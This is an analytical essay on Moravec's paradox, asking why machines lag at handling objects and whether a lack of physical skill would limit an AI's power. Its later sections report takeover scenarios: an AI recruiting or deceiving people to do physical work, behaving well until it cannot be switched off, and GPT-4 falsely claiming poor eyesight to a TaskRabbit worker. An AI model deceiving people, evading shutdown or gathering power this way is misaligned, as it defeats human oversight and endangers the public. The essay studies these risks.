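Narayanan's argument is a good reason not to predict that AI will automate scientific research before laundry just because people find research harder. In 1988, recognising faces, transcribing speech, holding a conversation, walking and handling objects were among the tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines. Machines have since become good at most of these, but not at handling objects, and Narayanan's argument doesn't explain why. A lack of interest can't be the reason, because engineers have been trying to build useful robot hands since the 1960s.

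### Evolution

Moravec attributed the pattern to natural selection. He wrote that the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI, thought this was partly right. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), he pointed out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. He suggested that a skill is hard to replicate in machines if it is old and getting better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it.

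Erdil also argued that evolution cannot have stored physical skills in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Erdil puts this at 400 megabytes, though two bits per pair would make it 750. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold by either estimate. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, how it learns and some basic instincts, but people have to learn the rest during their lives. Moravec's billion years of evolution would then have produced a very good way of learning to see and move, rather than the finished skills.

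Erdil estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's learning by age 30 takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems are trained with at least that much computation and far more data. Erdil concluded that where people still outperform these systems, the brain must be using better methods.

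Erdil then proposed a way to guess which tasks AI would automate first. If evolution has heavily optimized a skill, nearly everyone should be good at it, so people should differ little. Mathematicians, by contrast, can easily differ tenfold in how much research they produce. Erdil thinks we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outdo the typical person, which is why chess looks hard and picking up a cup looks easy. He therefore expected AI to automate a task sooner if the best people are much better than the typical person after the same amount of training.

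On this basis he expected mathematics, scientific reasoning, software engineering, writing, composing and parts of senior management to be automated before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. His forecasts for mathematics and software have held up well. But the large amount of code and mathematics on the internet would have supported the same forecasts, so their accuracy is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation.

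Commenters on Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the variance test. One suggested that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it, and pointed out that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill, and compared marathons with chess. The fastest runners finish in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, but giving an ordinary person 4.5 times as long to think would not let them beat the best chess players. However, this comparison depends on the units, since there is no obvious way to convert marathon times into chess wins.

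The larger problem with the evolutionary explanation is that it gets some of the order wrong. Four-limbed animals have walked on land for more than 300 million years, whereas hands as skilful as ours are at most a few million years old. By that reasoning, walking should be harder for machines than using hands, but robots learned to walk first.

Narayanan objects instead that Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs like STRIPS, Shakey's planner, which worked only in small worlds with fully specified rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which researchers used to list among the hard problems. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill but depends on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. If so, a skill's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, because new skills are built on old ones. Language models don't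 fit this view easily either, since they reason well about many subjects without first learning to see or move.

### The case of computer vision

Vision is the best test of the evolutionary explanation. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, and seeing was one of Moravec's two main examples of what computers could not do.

Machines became good at one important part of perception, recognising objects in photographs, within a few years. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct label was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15 per cent of the photographs wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. By 2015 the best networks made fewer than 5 per cent errors, about as many as a person who had practised the test.

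The main ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. Narayanan says the breakthrough had to wait until researchers started using graphics processors, chips designed for video games that can do many calculations at once. The networks also needed examples. ImageNet contained more than a million labelled photographs because people had put pictures on the web and others were paid to label them.

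Recognising objects in photographs is only part of seeing. Models in 2025 still struggled to recognise a person from a few moving dots, and Erdil could fairly reply that computers were good at multiplication 60 years before they could outline a cat in a photograph. But nobody using the evolutionary explanation in 2010 would have predicted how well computers would recognise objects by 2015. Narayanan thinks people now take similar false comfort from the difficulty of robotics, because a breakthrough could come at any time there too. The breakthrough in vision doesn't show that one in robotics is likely, but it shows that machines can learn a very old skill with more computing power and examples.

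### Recorded data

People have written down trillions of words but have recorded very little of how they move their hands. The company Physical Intelligence thinks this difference is what Moravec's paradox is really about. It argues that nobody posts instructions on the web for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone already knows how and partly because nobody could explain it. Machines can learn many things that people cannot program, but only from recorded examples.

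This explanation predicts that machines will master skills in the order people have recorded them. It fits vision and speech well. Speech researchers had recordings of telephone calls and broadcasts paired with transcripts, and in 2016 Microsoft reported that its software made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of phone calls. The explanation also accounts for why machines mastered language so completely, since writing is both a record of the skill and an example of it.

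The explanation that machines first master the skills people have recorded works less well for chess and walking. Deep Blue won by search, AlphaZero learned from its own games, and robots learned to walk mostly in simulation, so people didn't have to record the skill in any of these cases.

This explanation fits driving less well. A car can record its camera images along with the driver's steering and braking, which is the kind of paired data that robot hands lack. Self-driving companies have collected a great deal of it. Yet more than 15 years after Waymo began testing on public roads, driverless cars still serve only some places, so recorded examples evidently weren't enough.

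### Feedback

A machine can also learn by trying things, if it gets feedback on whether they worked. Narayanan suggests that AI became so good at chess because a program can play millions of games and get an immediate, accurate result for each one. Nobody can do the same for legal arguments, so he expects progress in law to be slower. On this view, the important difference between tasks is how easily their results can be checked, whether or not they involve a body.

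AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours while learning chess. A robot arm that tried to pick something up every 30 seconds, day and night, without breaking, would need about 42 years to make as many attempts. A thousand arms could do it in just over two weeks, but somebody would have to buy the arms, repair them and put the objects back each time.

Machines learned to walk before they learned to use hands because simulators can score a walk much more reliably than a grasp. The quality of feedback also explains some differences between mental tasks. AI models do very well at programming and at mathematics with definite answers, where a computer can check their work. Agents did worse at open-ended research, where the only judges were the scientists who read the papers.

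However, language models learned to write tactful replies and interesting essays even though no program can check for either quality. Their training relied on a simpler check of whether they predicted the next word of a text correctly. Recordings of a robot provide the same kind of check. But a network that copies text well usually produces text that is good enough to use, whereas a robot that copies movements nearly as well may still drop what it is holding.

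### Tolerance for error

A clumsy sentence can be revised, and many different sentences would have worked as well. In most physical tasks, fewer actions are acceptable and mistakes are harder to correct, as when a robot breaks a glass. This suggests that machines will master a skill sooner if many responses are acceptable and mistakes are easy to correct.

The explanation fits vision and driving particularly well. A photo library that mislabels one picture in twenty is still useful. But American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a company needs an extremely low rate of serious mistakes before it can remove the driver. Both tasks involve recognising objects in pictures, yet machines became good enough for photo libraries years before they were good enough for cars.

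A single bad move can lose a chess game, but a program can try out millions of moves in memory before it plays one. An AI model can likewise run its own code and fix the errors before showing the code to anyone. A robot hand can't test a grip without touching the object, unless it has an accurate simulation of it.

This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any task that a machine has mastered can be described as forgiving. It also does little to explain the timing. Conversation was as forgiving in 1970 as in 2020, but no computer in 1970 could hold one. Robots can retry a badly folded towel any number of times, yet robots that do household laundry are still at the laboratory stage. Tolerance for error does more to explain when people start relying on a machine than how the machine acquires the skill.

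### Hardware and investment

Robots may also lag because their bodies aren't good enough, or because fewer people have worked on robotics. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the gap between robotics and AI to unequal funding and staffing.

Poor hardware explains some failures, such as Physical Intelligence's with the shirt sleeve. But, as Russ Tedrake pointed out, existing robots can do far more when a person controls them remotely. *RoboWits* (2026) describes a test in which three people controlling a simulated robot solved all 60 tasks between them, with a two-minute limit on each trial. The simulated robot had no worn cables or weak motors, so the result shows only that a person's judgement was enough to do these tasks with that robot's design.

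Investment doesn't explain very well why language came first. Self-driving cars received enormous investment and still took a long time, whereas a small university group produced the breakthrough in vision. Investment also tends to follow success, as when companies spent heavily on language models after the models had begun to work, and copying a program costs much less than building another robot. But investment does affect how fast the other shortages shrink, because robots, operators and recordings cost money.

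### Comparing the explanations

Every one of these explanations predicts that handling objects will be hard for machines, so the difficulty of handling objects can't tell us which is right. The other skills are more useful. The table shows whether each explanation, taken by itself, fits the point at which machines became good at a skill:

| Skill | Machines became good | Evolution | Recorded data | Feedback | Tolerance | Hardware and investment |
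|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012–15 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribing speech | About 2016 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | Early 2020s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Walking on known ground | About 2020 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Driving | 2020s, in some places | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
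| Handling varied objects | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are rough judgements, and someone else might change several cells. Still, recorded data and feedback both look like ways of getting experience. A machine can learn a skill if it can easily get a lot of relevant experience, either from records people have left, as with language, or from attempts that a computer can make and score, as with chess and walking. Object handling has had neither source, because people didn't record their grips and simulators model contact inaccurately.

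Low tolerance for mistakes accounts for much of the delay between a machine that usually works and one that people trust. Driving shows this most clearly, because self-driving cars had plenty of recorded experience to learn from. Robots that handle objects in a home have little such experience and also face low tolerance for mistakes, which is a good reason to expect them later than self-driving cars.

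Evolution may still explain why people are so good with their hands, but it is a poor guide to what machines will learn next, because engineers can sometimes make up for less efficient learning with far more examples.

### Autor and the jobs that computers left alone

Economists faced a version of this puzzle, because computers had replaced many bookkeepers but few scientists or cleaners. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, David Autor attributed this to tacit knowledge and named the problem "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers could automate routine tasks, which follow a complete set of explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work. Employers had a strong reason to automate them, since by one estimate he cites, the cost of computation has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did sums by hand.

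Many routine jobs paid middling wages. Employment therefore grew in well-paid professional work and in poorly paid service work such as cleaning, and shrank in between. Economists call this job polarisation. Autor thinks computerisation was one of several causes, which also included trade with lower-wage countries and the decline of trade unions.

Unlike Moravec, Autor grouped developing a hypothesis with organising a closet, as things computers could not do. He wrote that computers were often less sophisticated than preschool children at such tasks. On his account, scientists and cleaners were both safe from automation because neither could write down how they did their work.

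He described two ways for engineers to get round the problem. One is to change the surroundings so that the machine doesn't need the missing knowledge. Robots install windscreens on car assembly lines, where every car arrives in the same position, but repair shops employ people, because replacing a broken windscreen takes constant adjustment. Cars also depend on altered surroundings. Roads and other paved surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the mainland United States, an area roughly the size of Ohio.

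Autor's most detailed example was Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Its robots did the predictable part of the job, sliding under shelves and carrying them across a flat warehouse floor to workers, who picked out the goods by hand with the help of a laser pointer. Autor wrote in 2014 that no practical robot could replace the pickers. Amazon's Vulcan robot now does some of the picking.

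The other way is to let the machine infer the rules from examples. This has removed Autor's obstacle for tacit skills that have left plenty of examples. A network trained on labelled pictures, for example, can recognize chairs that no list of features covers. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne forecast that automation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites this forecast as one that later methods overturned.

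Learning from examples has therefore made one of Autor's two groups of safe jobs, office work that relies on judgement, much more exposed to AI. The other, manual work that relies on dexterity, has changed less. Schaal (2025) tried to measure this difference in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. He had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations on four criteria: how much people differ at the task, how much digital data exists about it, how much tacit knowledge it takes, and whether the brain has a natural advantage over neural networks. He gave the four ratings equal weight and averaged them for each occupation.

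Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and construction, farming and maintenance as the least. Power-line installers and quarry workers were near the bottom. The scores were also negatively correlated with three indexes that economists had built before language models, including Frey and Osborne's, which suggests that views had changed about which kinds of work were most open to automation.

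Schaal's index doesn't test the explanations, because he told the models which factors to look for and didn't check the scores against jobs that AI had taken over. One of the models rated anyone called a "technician" as highly exposed, whatever the job involved. Still, his ratings suggest that being hard to explain no longer protects a job, because in them better-paid work involved more tacit knowledge and was also more exposed overall.

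Tacit knowledge may still protect experienced staff, because they learned much of it at work and nobody recorded it. Schaal cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in such jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause. If it is the main one, the divide between junior and senior staff looks much like the one between writing and handling objects, because machines have learned what people recorded but not yet the rest.

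### What is left of Dreyfus's case

Each explanation retains a different part of what Dreyfus believed. Erdil's account of evolution is close to the Dreyfus brothers' suspicion that a network might need the brain's built-in structure to generalise as people do. But Erdil regards that structure as an engineering advantage that more data and computing power can partly replace, and the success of language models supports his view.

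The explanation that robots lack recorded data fits Dreyfus's central claim that people can't turn know-how into rules. If someone could write down how to scrub a pan, robots wouldn't need so many demonstrations. But the same explanation undermines his claim that a speaker needs a human body, because written text turned out to contain enough about human concerns for a machine to learn from.

Learning from feedback fits Dreyfus's view that people learn by acting and finding out what works. He thought such learning required needs and feelings, but machines have learned chess and walking from a score instead. His view that people judge by what matters to them has not been refuted, however, for tasks where nobody can define a good score, such as choosing a research question.

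If machines mastered language first because it tolerates more error, very little of Dreyfus's argument holds apart from his observation that learners improve when they feel responsible for the result. If the reason was hardware and investment, none of it holds, because a shortage of good motors or money is exactly the kind of practical difficulty he thought AI researchers were wrong to blame.

### A difficulty of principle or of supply?

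A difficulty is one of principle if no amount of data, computing power or money would remove it. Dreyfus thought that rule-following programs faced such a difficulty, and for most everyday skills he was probably right. There is little evidence that trained networks face one with physical skills. Robots have turned socks inside out and made sandwiches using the same general methods that produced language models, although they were slow and often failed. In the 2000s computer vision looked at least as hard as handling objects does now, and it turned out to need examples and faster chips.

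But robots lack more than hours of data. A five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience. Generalist, the robot-model startup, had more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data by November 2025, about twelve times as much, yet robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less well than a five-year-old does.

Part of the reason is probably what those hours contain. A child feels everything it touches and chooses what to try next, whereas most robot recordings contain no touch and show somebody else's choices. Better sensors and more practice could supply what is missing, though nobody yet knows how to build a sense of touch as rich as a child's. The brain may also learn more from each hour, as Erdil believes. If so, researchers would have to discover how it does that, and more spending alone wouldn't be enough. Matching the brain would still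 be possible in principle, because it is a physical system and Dreyfus himself granted that a computer could, in theory, simulate one.

The best evidence of a fundamental obstacle to manual skill in machines would be robots that had good hands, a sense of touch and hugely varied experience, and still stopped improving. Nobody has built such robots. In Toyota's experiments, which used far less data, performance on difficult simulated tasks was still rising when the data ran out.

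## How far does a lack of physical skill limit what an AI could do?

Robots lack varied experience, a good sense of touch and perhaps a better way of learning, so machines may stay clumsy for some time. The embodiment objection also depends on its last premise, that a system lagging in physical skill cannot gain great power over the world. In support of this premise, people have argued variously that an AI without hands might be unable to act, to keep its own machinery running, or to stop somebody switching it off.

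### The objection before 2015

In November 2014, several famous people from outside the field were warning about malevolent AI. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the can-collecting robot Herbert, told readers to relax in a Robohub article, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that such an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people". He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which researchers at MIT had only recently managed, and he expected the work to take centuries.

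Most of the essay is about understanding and intention. Brooks's main example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, iRobot. It circles wherever it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, but it has no concept of people or houses. Brooks doesn't explain why an AI would need its own hands when a general doesn't, and "other tools" could include a telephone or a bank account. He also wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a system with broad knowledge to a robot like the Roomba, but researchers have since done this many times.

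The argument that machines depend on people to maintain them is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve and rule people. A scholar in the novel considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help. He answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He adds that many people already spend their lives tending machines. But people, unlike bees, can refuse to do the work, which weakens the comparison.

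In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought people would still feel humbled. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that even a vastly intelligent machine would have to wait for slow experiments in the physical world.

### Borrowed hands

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described how an AI without hands could use someone else's. In his scenario, an AI designs tiny machines, orders the materials online, and pays, blackmails or fools one person into assembling them. Those machines can then build better ones. The scenario assumes a technology nobody has built and a design that works with hardly any experiments. But the idea of getting a person to do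 the physical work doesn't depend on that technology.

Yudkowsky had also tried to show that a person in charge of the switch might not use it. In 2002 he played an AI locked inside a computer and typed messages to volunteers who were sure they would never let it out. The first two let him out, and he won three of five games. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how he won, and letting someone win a game is much easier than releasing a dangerous machine.

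Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that could give an AI great power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. None of them requires a body, though technology research would usually need somebody to do the physical work. Bostrom also argued that an AI that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. An off switch therefore helps only if people realize in time that they should use it.

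Both writers assumed an AI far cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. The computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. If training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one humanlike mind uses 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the same amount of computing would run roughly 300 million minds for a year. These copies would still lack physical skill, however, and might all be competing for the same human workers.

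### When AI systems hire people

In 2023, testers at the Alignment Research Center helped OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

RentAHuman, a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, launched in February 2026. Its jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launching, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026).

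There was much less work than this suggests. Semafor counted more than 11,000 job advertisements, but Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public listings on 20 February, offering 12,049 places for workers at a median of $25 per worker. There were more than 50,000 applications, yet requesters seem to have filled only about 295 places, or 2.4 per cent. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's two days of work on the site, which earned him or her nothing.

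It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI systems. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, which people can use too. Nearly all the listings were labelled "human", including every one from those channels, so the labels don't show which employers were AI systems. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later audited 779 tasks that were on the site at the end of May. Almost half required physical action, but requesters had cancelled 404 of the tasks, and only 72 listings, from 20 account names, named an agent or bot as the requester. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

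RentAHuman therefore had far more people offering to work than AI agents with the money and need to hire them. The number of registered workers is evidence that many people don't mind the idea of working for a machine, though signing up is free. RentAHuman says on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, that it now supplies workers for an AI-managed laundromat.

Andon Labs has given an AI agent steadier control over human workers. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, a shop in San Francisco with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, but the shop lost money. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It later decided to dismiss a worker for repeated lateness,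 and people took part in the final decision, according to the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026).

The staff could do the physical work, so Luna's problems came from poor judgement and a limited memory. But its authority also came from Andon Labs, which formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Lukas Petersson, the company's chief executive, said at a Fortune conference in June 2026 that its AI does best with simple operations such as vending machines. Cafés are messier, he said, partly because "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning software can't operate one directly. An AI that nobody had put in charge would have to find its own way to sign a lease and pay wages, perhaps through a front company or a human accomplice.

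### Persuasion and authority

AI systems can be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

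A donation or a change of opinion takes a few minutes, whereas running a power station takes a trained crew for decades. An AI probably wouldn't need unusual persuasiveness to get ordinary work done, because people already do it for wages. It would need that to get people to break rules, keep secrets or ignore a warning, and these experiments are weaker evidence that it could. Even if only one person in a thousand would agree to a request, the AI could ask several thousand people with little effort, but everyone who refused would be a possible witness.

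An AI may be able to get people to do physical work more easily through authority than through persuasion. Ride-hailing drivers already get their next destination from an app, and in Amazon's Kiva warehouses a laser pointer showed workers which item to pick up. An AI in charge of such a system would direct workers who are used to following instructions from software and might not notice that anything had changed.

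### Four kinds of power

Whether an AI needs physical skill depends on what kind of power it would have:

| Kind of power | Does it need physical skill of its own? | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Causing damage | Often not | Systems it can reach through a network, or people it can deceive |
| Gaining money or influence | No | Customers, listeners, and usually a person or company to hold the account |
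| Replacing human labour | Not for desk work; yes for most physical work | People for every job that machines can't do |
| Surviving without people | Yes | Nothing, by definition |

Human hackers have already caused physical damage or disruption from a distance. In December 2015 an attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Physical skill still matters for recovery. The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by sending engineers to the substations to operate the switches by hand, so an attacker without physical skill may find it easier to cause a disruption than to prolong it.

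Gaining money and influence has never required much manual skill, and a successful investor or preacher may have none. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, but its human creator still supervised it. The barriers to an AI gaining money and influence are mostly legal and social. A bank can freeze an account and a platform can delete a profile, though a skilful AI might have many accounts and profiles.

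A lack of physical skill would limit how much human labour an AI could replace, because a large share of work involves handling things or being in a particular place. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. An AI without a body could in principle take over all of these jobs, which would cause enormous upheaval but leave the other 63 per cent to people.

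Suppose everyone who lost a desk job moved into physical work and became as productive as the people already doing it. The physical workforce would grow from 63 per cent of workers to 100 per cent, so physical output could rise to at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times its current level unless something else made each worker more productive. By the same reasoning, output could grow 20-fold if machines could do all but one task in twenty. A lack of physical skill may therefore greatly limit how far an AI could expand industry, while making little difference to whether it could influence a government.

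### Why needing workers might restrain an AI

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two hands of his own and must borrow the rest from his subjects to beat them, so he would fall if people simply stopped serving him. An AI has no hands of its own, so the same argument should apply to it.

Computers need constant physical attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and Meta attributed most of them to hardware. Software almost always restarted the run without human help, but people still have to replace dead chips and cables. The replacements come from a long supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. People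 also run the power stations, repair the power lines and mine the copper.

This dependence would end with what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes it as a population of AIs that, if a plague killed every human, could repair its machines, keep the power stations running, and mine what it needed to expand. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes this as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. As of late 2026, no AI system is close to it, and robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

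Needing human workers restrains an AI in two ways. The workers can refuse to work, and an AI that wants to keep running has a reason not to kill them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, relies partly on the second restraint in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He thinks an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade people to help while it stayed hidden, and could keep operating after society collapsed. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports his conclusion that the plan would fail without all four. He adds that developers are already building some of these capabilities, even if unintentionally.

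Vermeer's last condition matters only if the plan takes a long time or the AI cares what happens to it afterwards. An AI indifferent to its own survival wouldn't have to maintain itself for long after a quick attack, and an AI that wanted to rule people wouldn't need to survive without them, any more than a dictator does. Dependence on workers is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would wipe out humanity soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could control a country.

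La Boétie's remedy is also hard to carry out, because subjects rarely all stop serving at once. Someone who refuses alone loses a wage or worse, and other people may take the job. Workers at a data centre would also have to know that something was wrong, and they might disagree about it. People do have the power to refuse, but they would have to organise to use it.

### Directing human workers

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought expect AI's dependence on human workers to end gradually. They describe three phases. First, AI directs human labour and makes it more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The last phase depends on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things with atomic precision. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the first phase alone could raise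 physical output tenfold within a few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gives an example of the first phase in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. A superintelligent AI could coach unskilled people through construction work over their phones. This would get around the problem of robot hands, because almost every adult already has capable hands. Many jobs take years to learn mainly because workers have to know what to do, and an AI could tell an untrained person which valves to close and in what order.

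An AI would have more trouble passing on know-how. It can tell somebody to weld a joint, but it can't easily explain how the hand should move, for the reasons Polanyi and Dreyfus gave. A novice would still have to practise, even with an excellent coach.

Coaching alone would also fall well short of a tenfold increase. In 1990 the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that a worker one standard deviation above average produced about 19 per cent more than the average worker in routine jobs, and about 48 per cent more in highly complex jobs. If coaching lifted an average worker by two standard deviations, to about the top 2 per cent, output would rise by 38 per cent in routine jobs and 96 per cent in highly complex ones. The rest would have to come from better-organised factories, new machinery, and people moving out of office work.

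David Manheim, one of the critics, thinks the Forethought estimate is too low, according to a comment on *The industrial explosion*. He objects that it relies too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality, in which very few people are far above average. If the best workers are many times better than average, AI could gain much more by bringing others up to their level, but only if it can teach what makes the best workers better.

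### Robots that build robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast an economy could grow if it needed no workers. Binder starts from the 2017 American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the aluminium an aircraft maker buys from a smelter. Binder then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made.

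An invented example shows why the rate is so high. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth 100 units, produce 60 units of goods a year, and lose 10 units to wear. If people consume four-fifths of the output, 12 units are left to invest, and after wear the stock grows by only 2 per cent. Investing more would do little good today, because nobody would be available to operate the extra machines. If robots could operate them, the economy could reinvest all 60 units, and the stock would grow by 50 per cent a year and double in about 20 months. Binder finds that the real American industries could double their output in about a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. If they reinvested only half their output, doubling would take 20 months.

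Robots would be a small part of the cost. Binder notes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes, growth would hardly slow. It would be slower at first, though, because there are few robots today and the tools for making them are scarce. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

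Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is nearly true by definition, because steering a robot from another building is a remote job. But AI could master desk work long before teleoperation, since the best general models in 2026 were excellent at mathematics and still poor at grasping objects.

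Binder also thinks that factories need less dexterity than people suppose. Amputees farm and weld with simple two-pronged hooks, and a machine could have a tool fixed to its arm instead of gripping one. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform production, but not simply by having humanoids take over human jobs in existing factories. If engineers redesign factories around machines, the limits of robot hands will matter less there than in homes, where people want to keep their existing pans and stairs.

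Building factories and making parts would also take time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if the world's entire current supply went into humanoids, makers could build only about 500,000 a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries.

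Mines typically take several years to open. An automated economy could still double more often than that, because its managers could start several mines at once. If robots doubled every year and a mine took three years, the managers would have to start enough mines now to supply eight times as many robots. They would have to commit a lot of labour and equipment long before any ore came out.

Arvind Narayanan expects a slower transition for another reason. In AI as Normal Technology he points out that electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories because the supporting infrastructure didn't exist yet. Binder replies that AI workers would join the economy more like skilled labourers than like a new kind of engine, and that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. This reply is stronger for software than for robots, which need space, repairs and safety rules. Governments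 could also ban robots, but Binder doubts this would last, since any country that allowed them would soon be much richer.

Human workers would lose their leverage over an AI well before robots could do everything. Denain and Rivière estimate that building factories to make ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000, not counting suppliers. A company or government could pay a workforce that small very well and watch it closely. Binder makes a similar point about states, which have always needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers. A government with an automated industrial base could ignore its people, as some rulers of oil-rich countries already do, and an AI in control of such a base could do the same.

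## How long could the gap in physical skill last?

An AI that depends on human workers can't easily ignore them until robots can do their jobs. For about fifty years, people have been predicting when that will happen. Some of their dates have passed, and self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into an ordinary service.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

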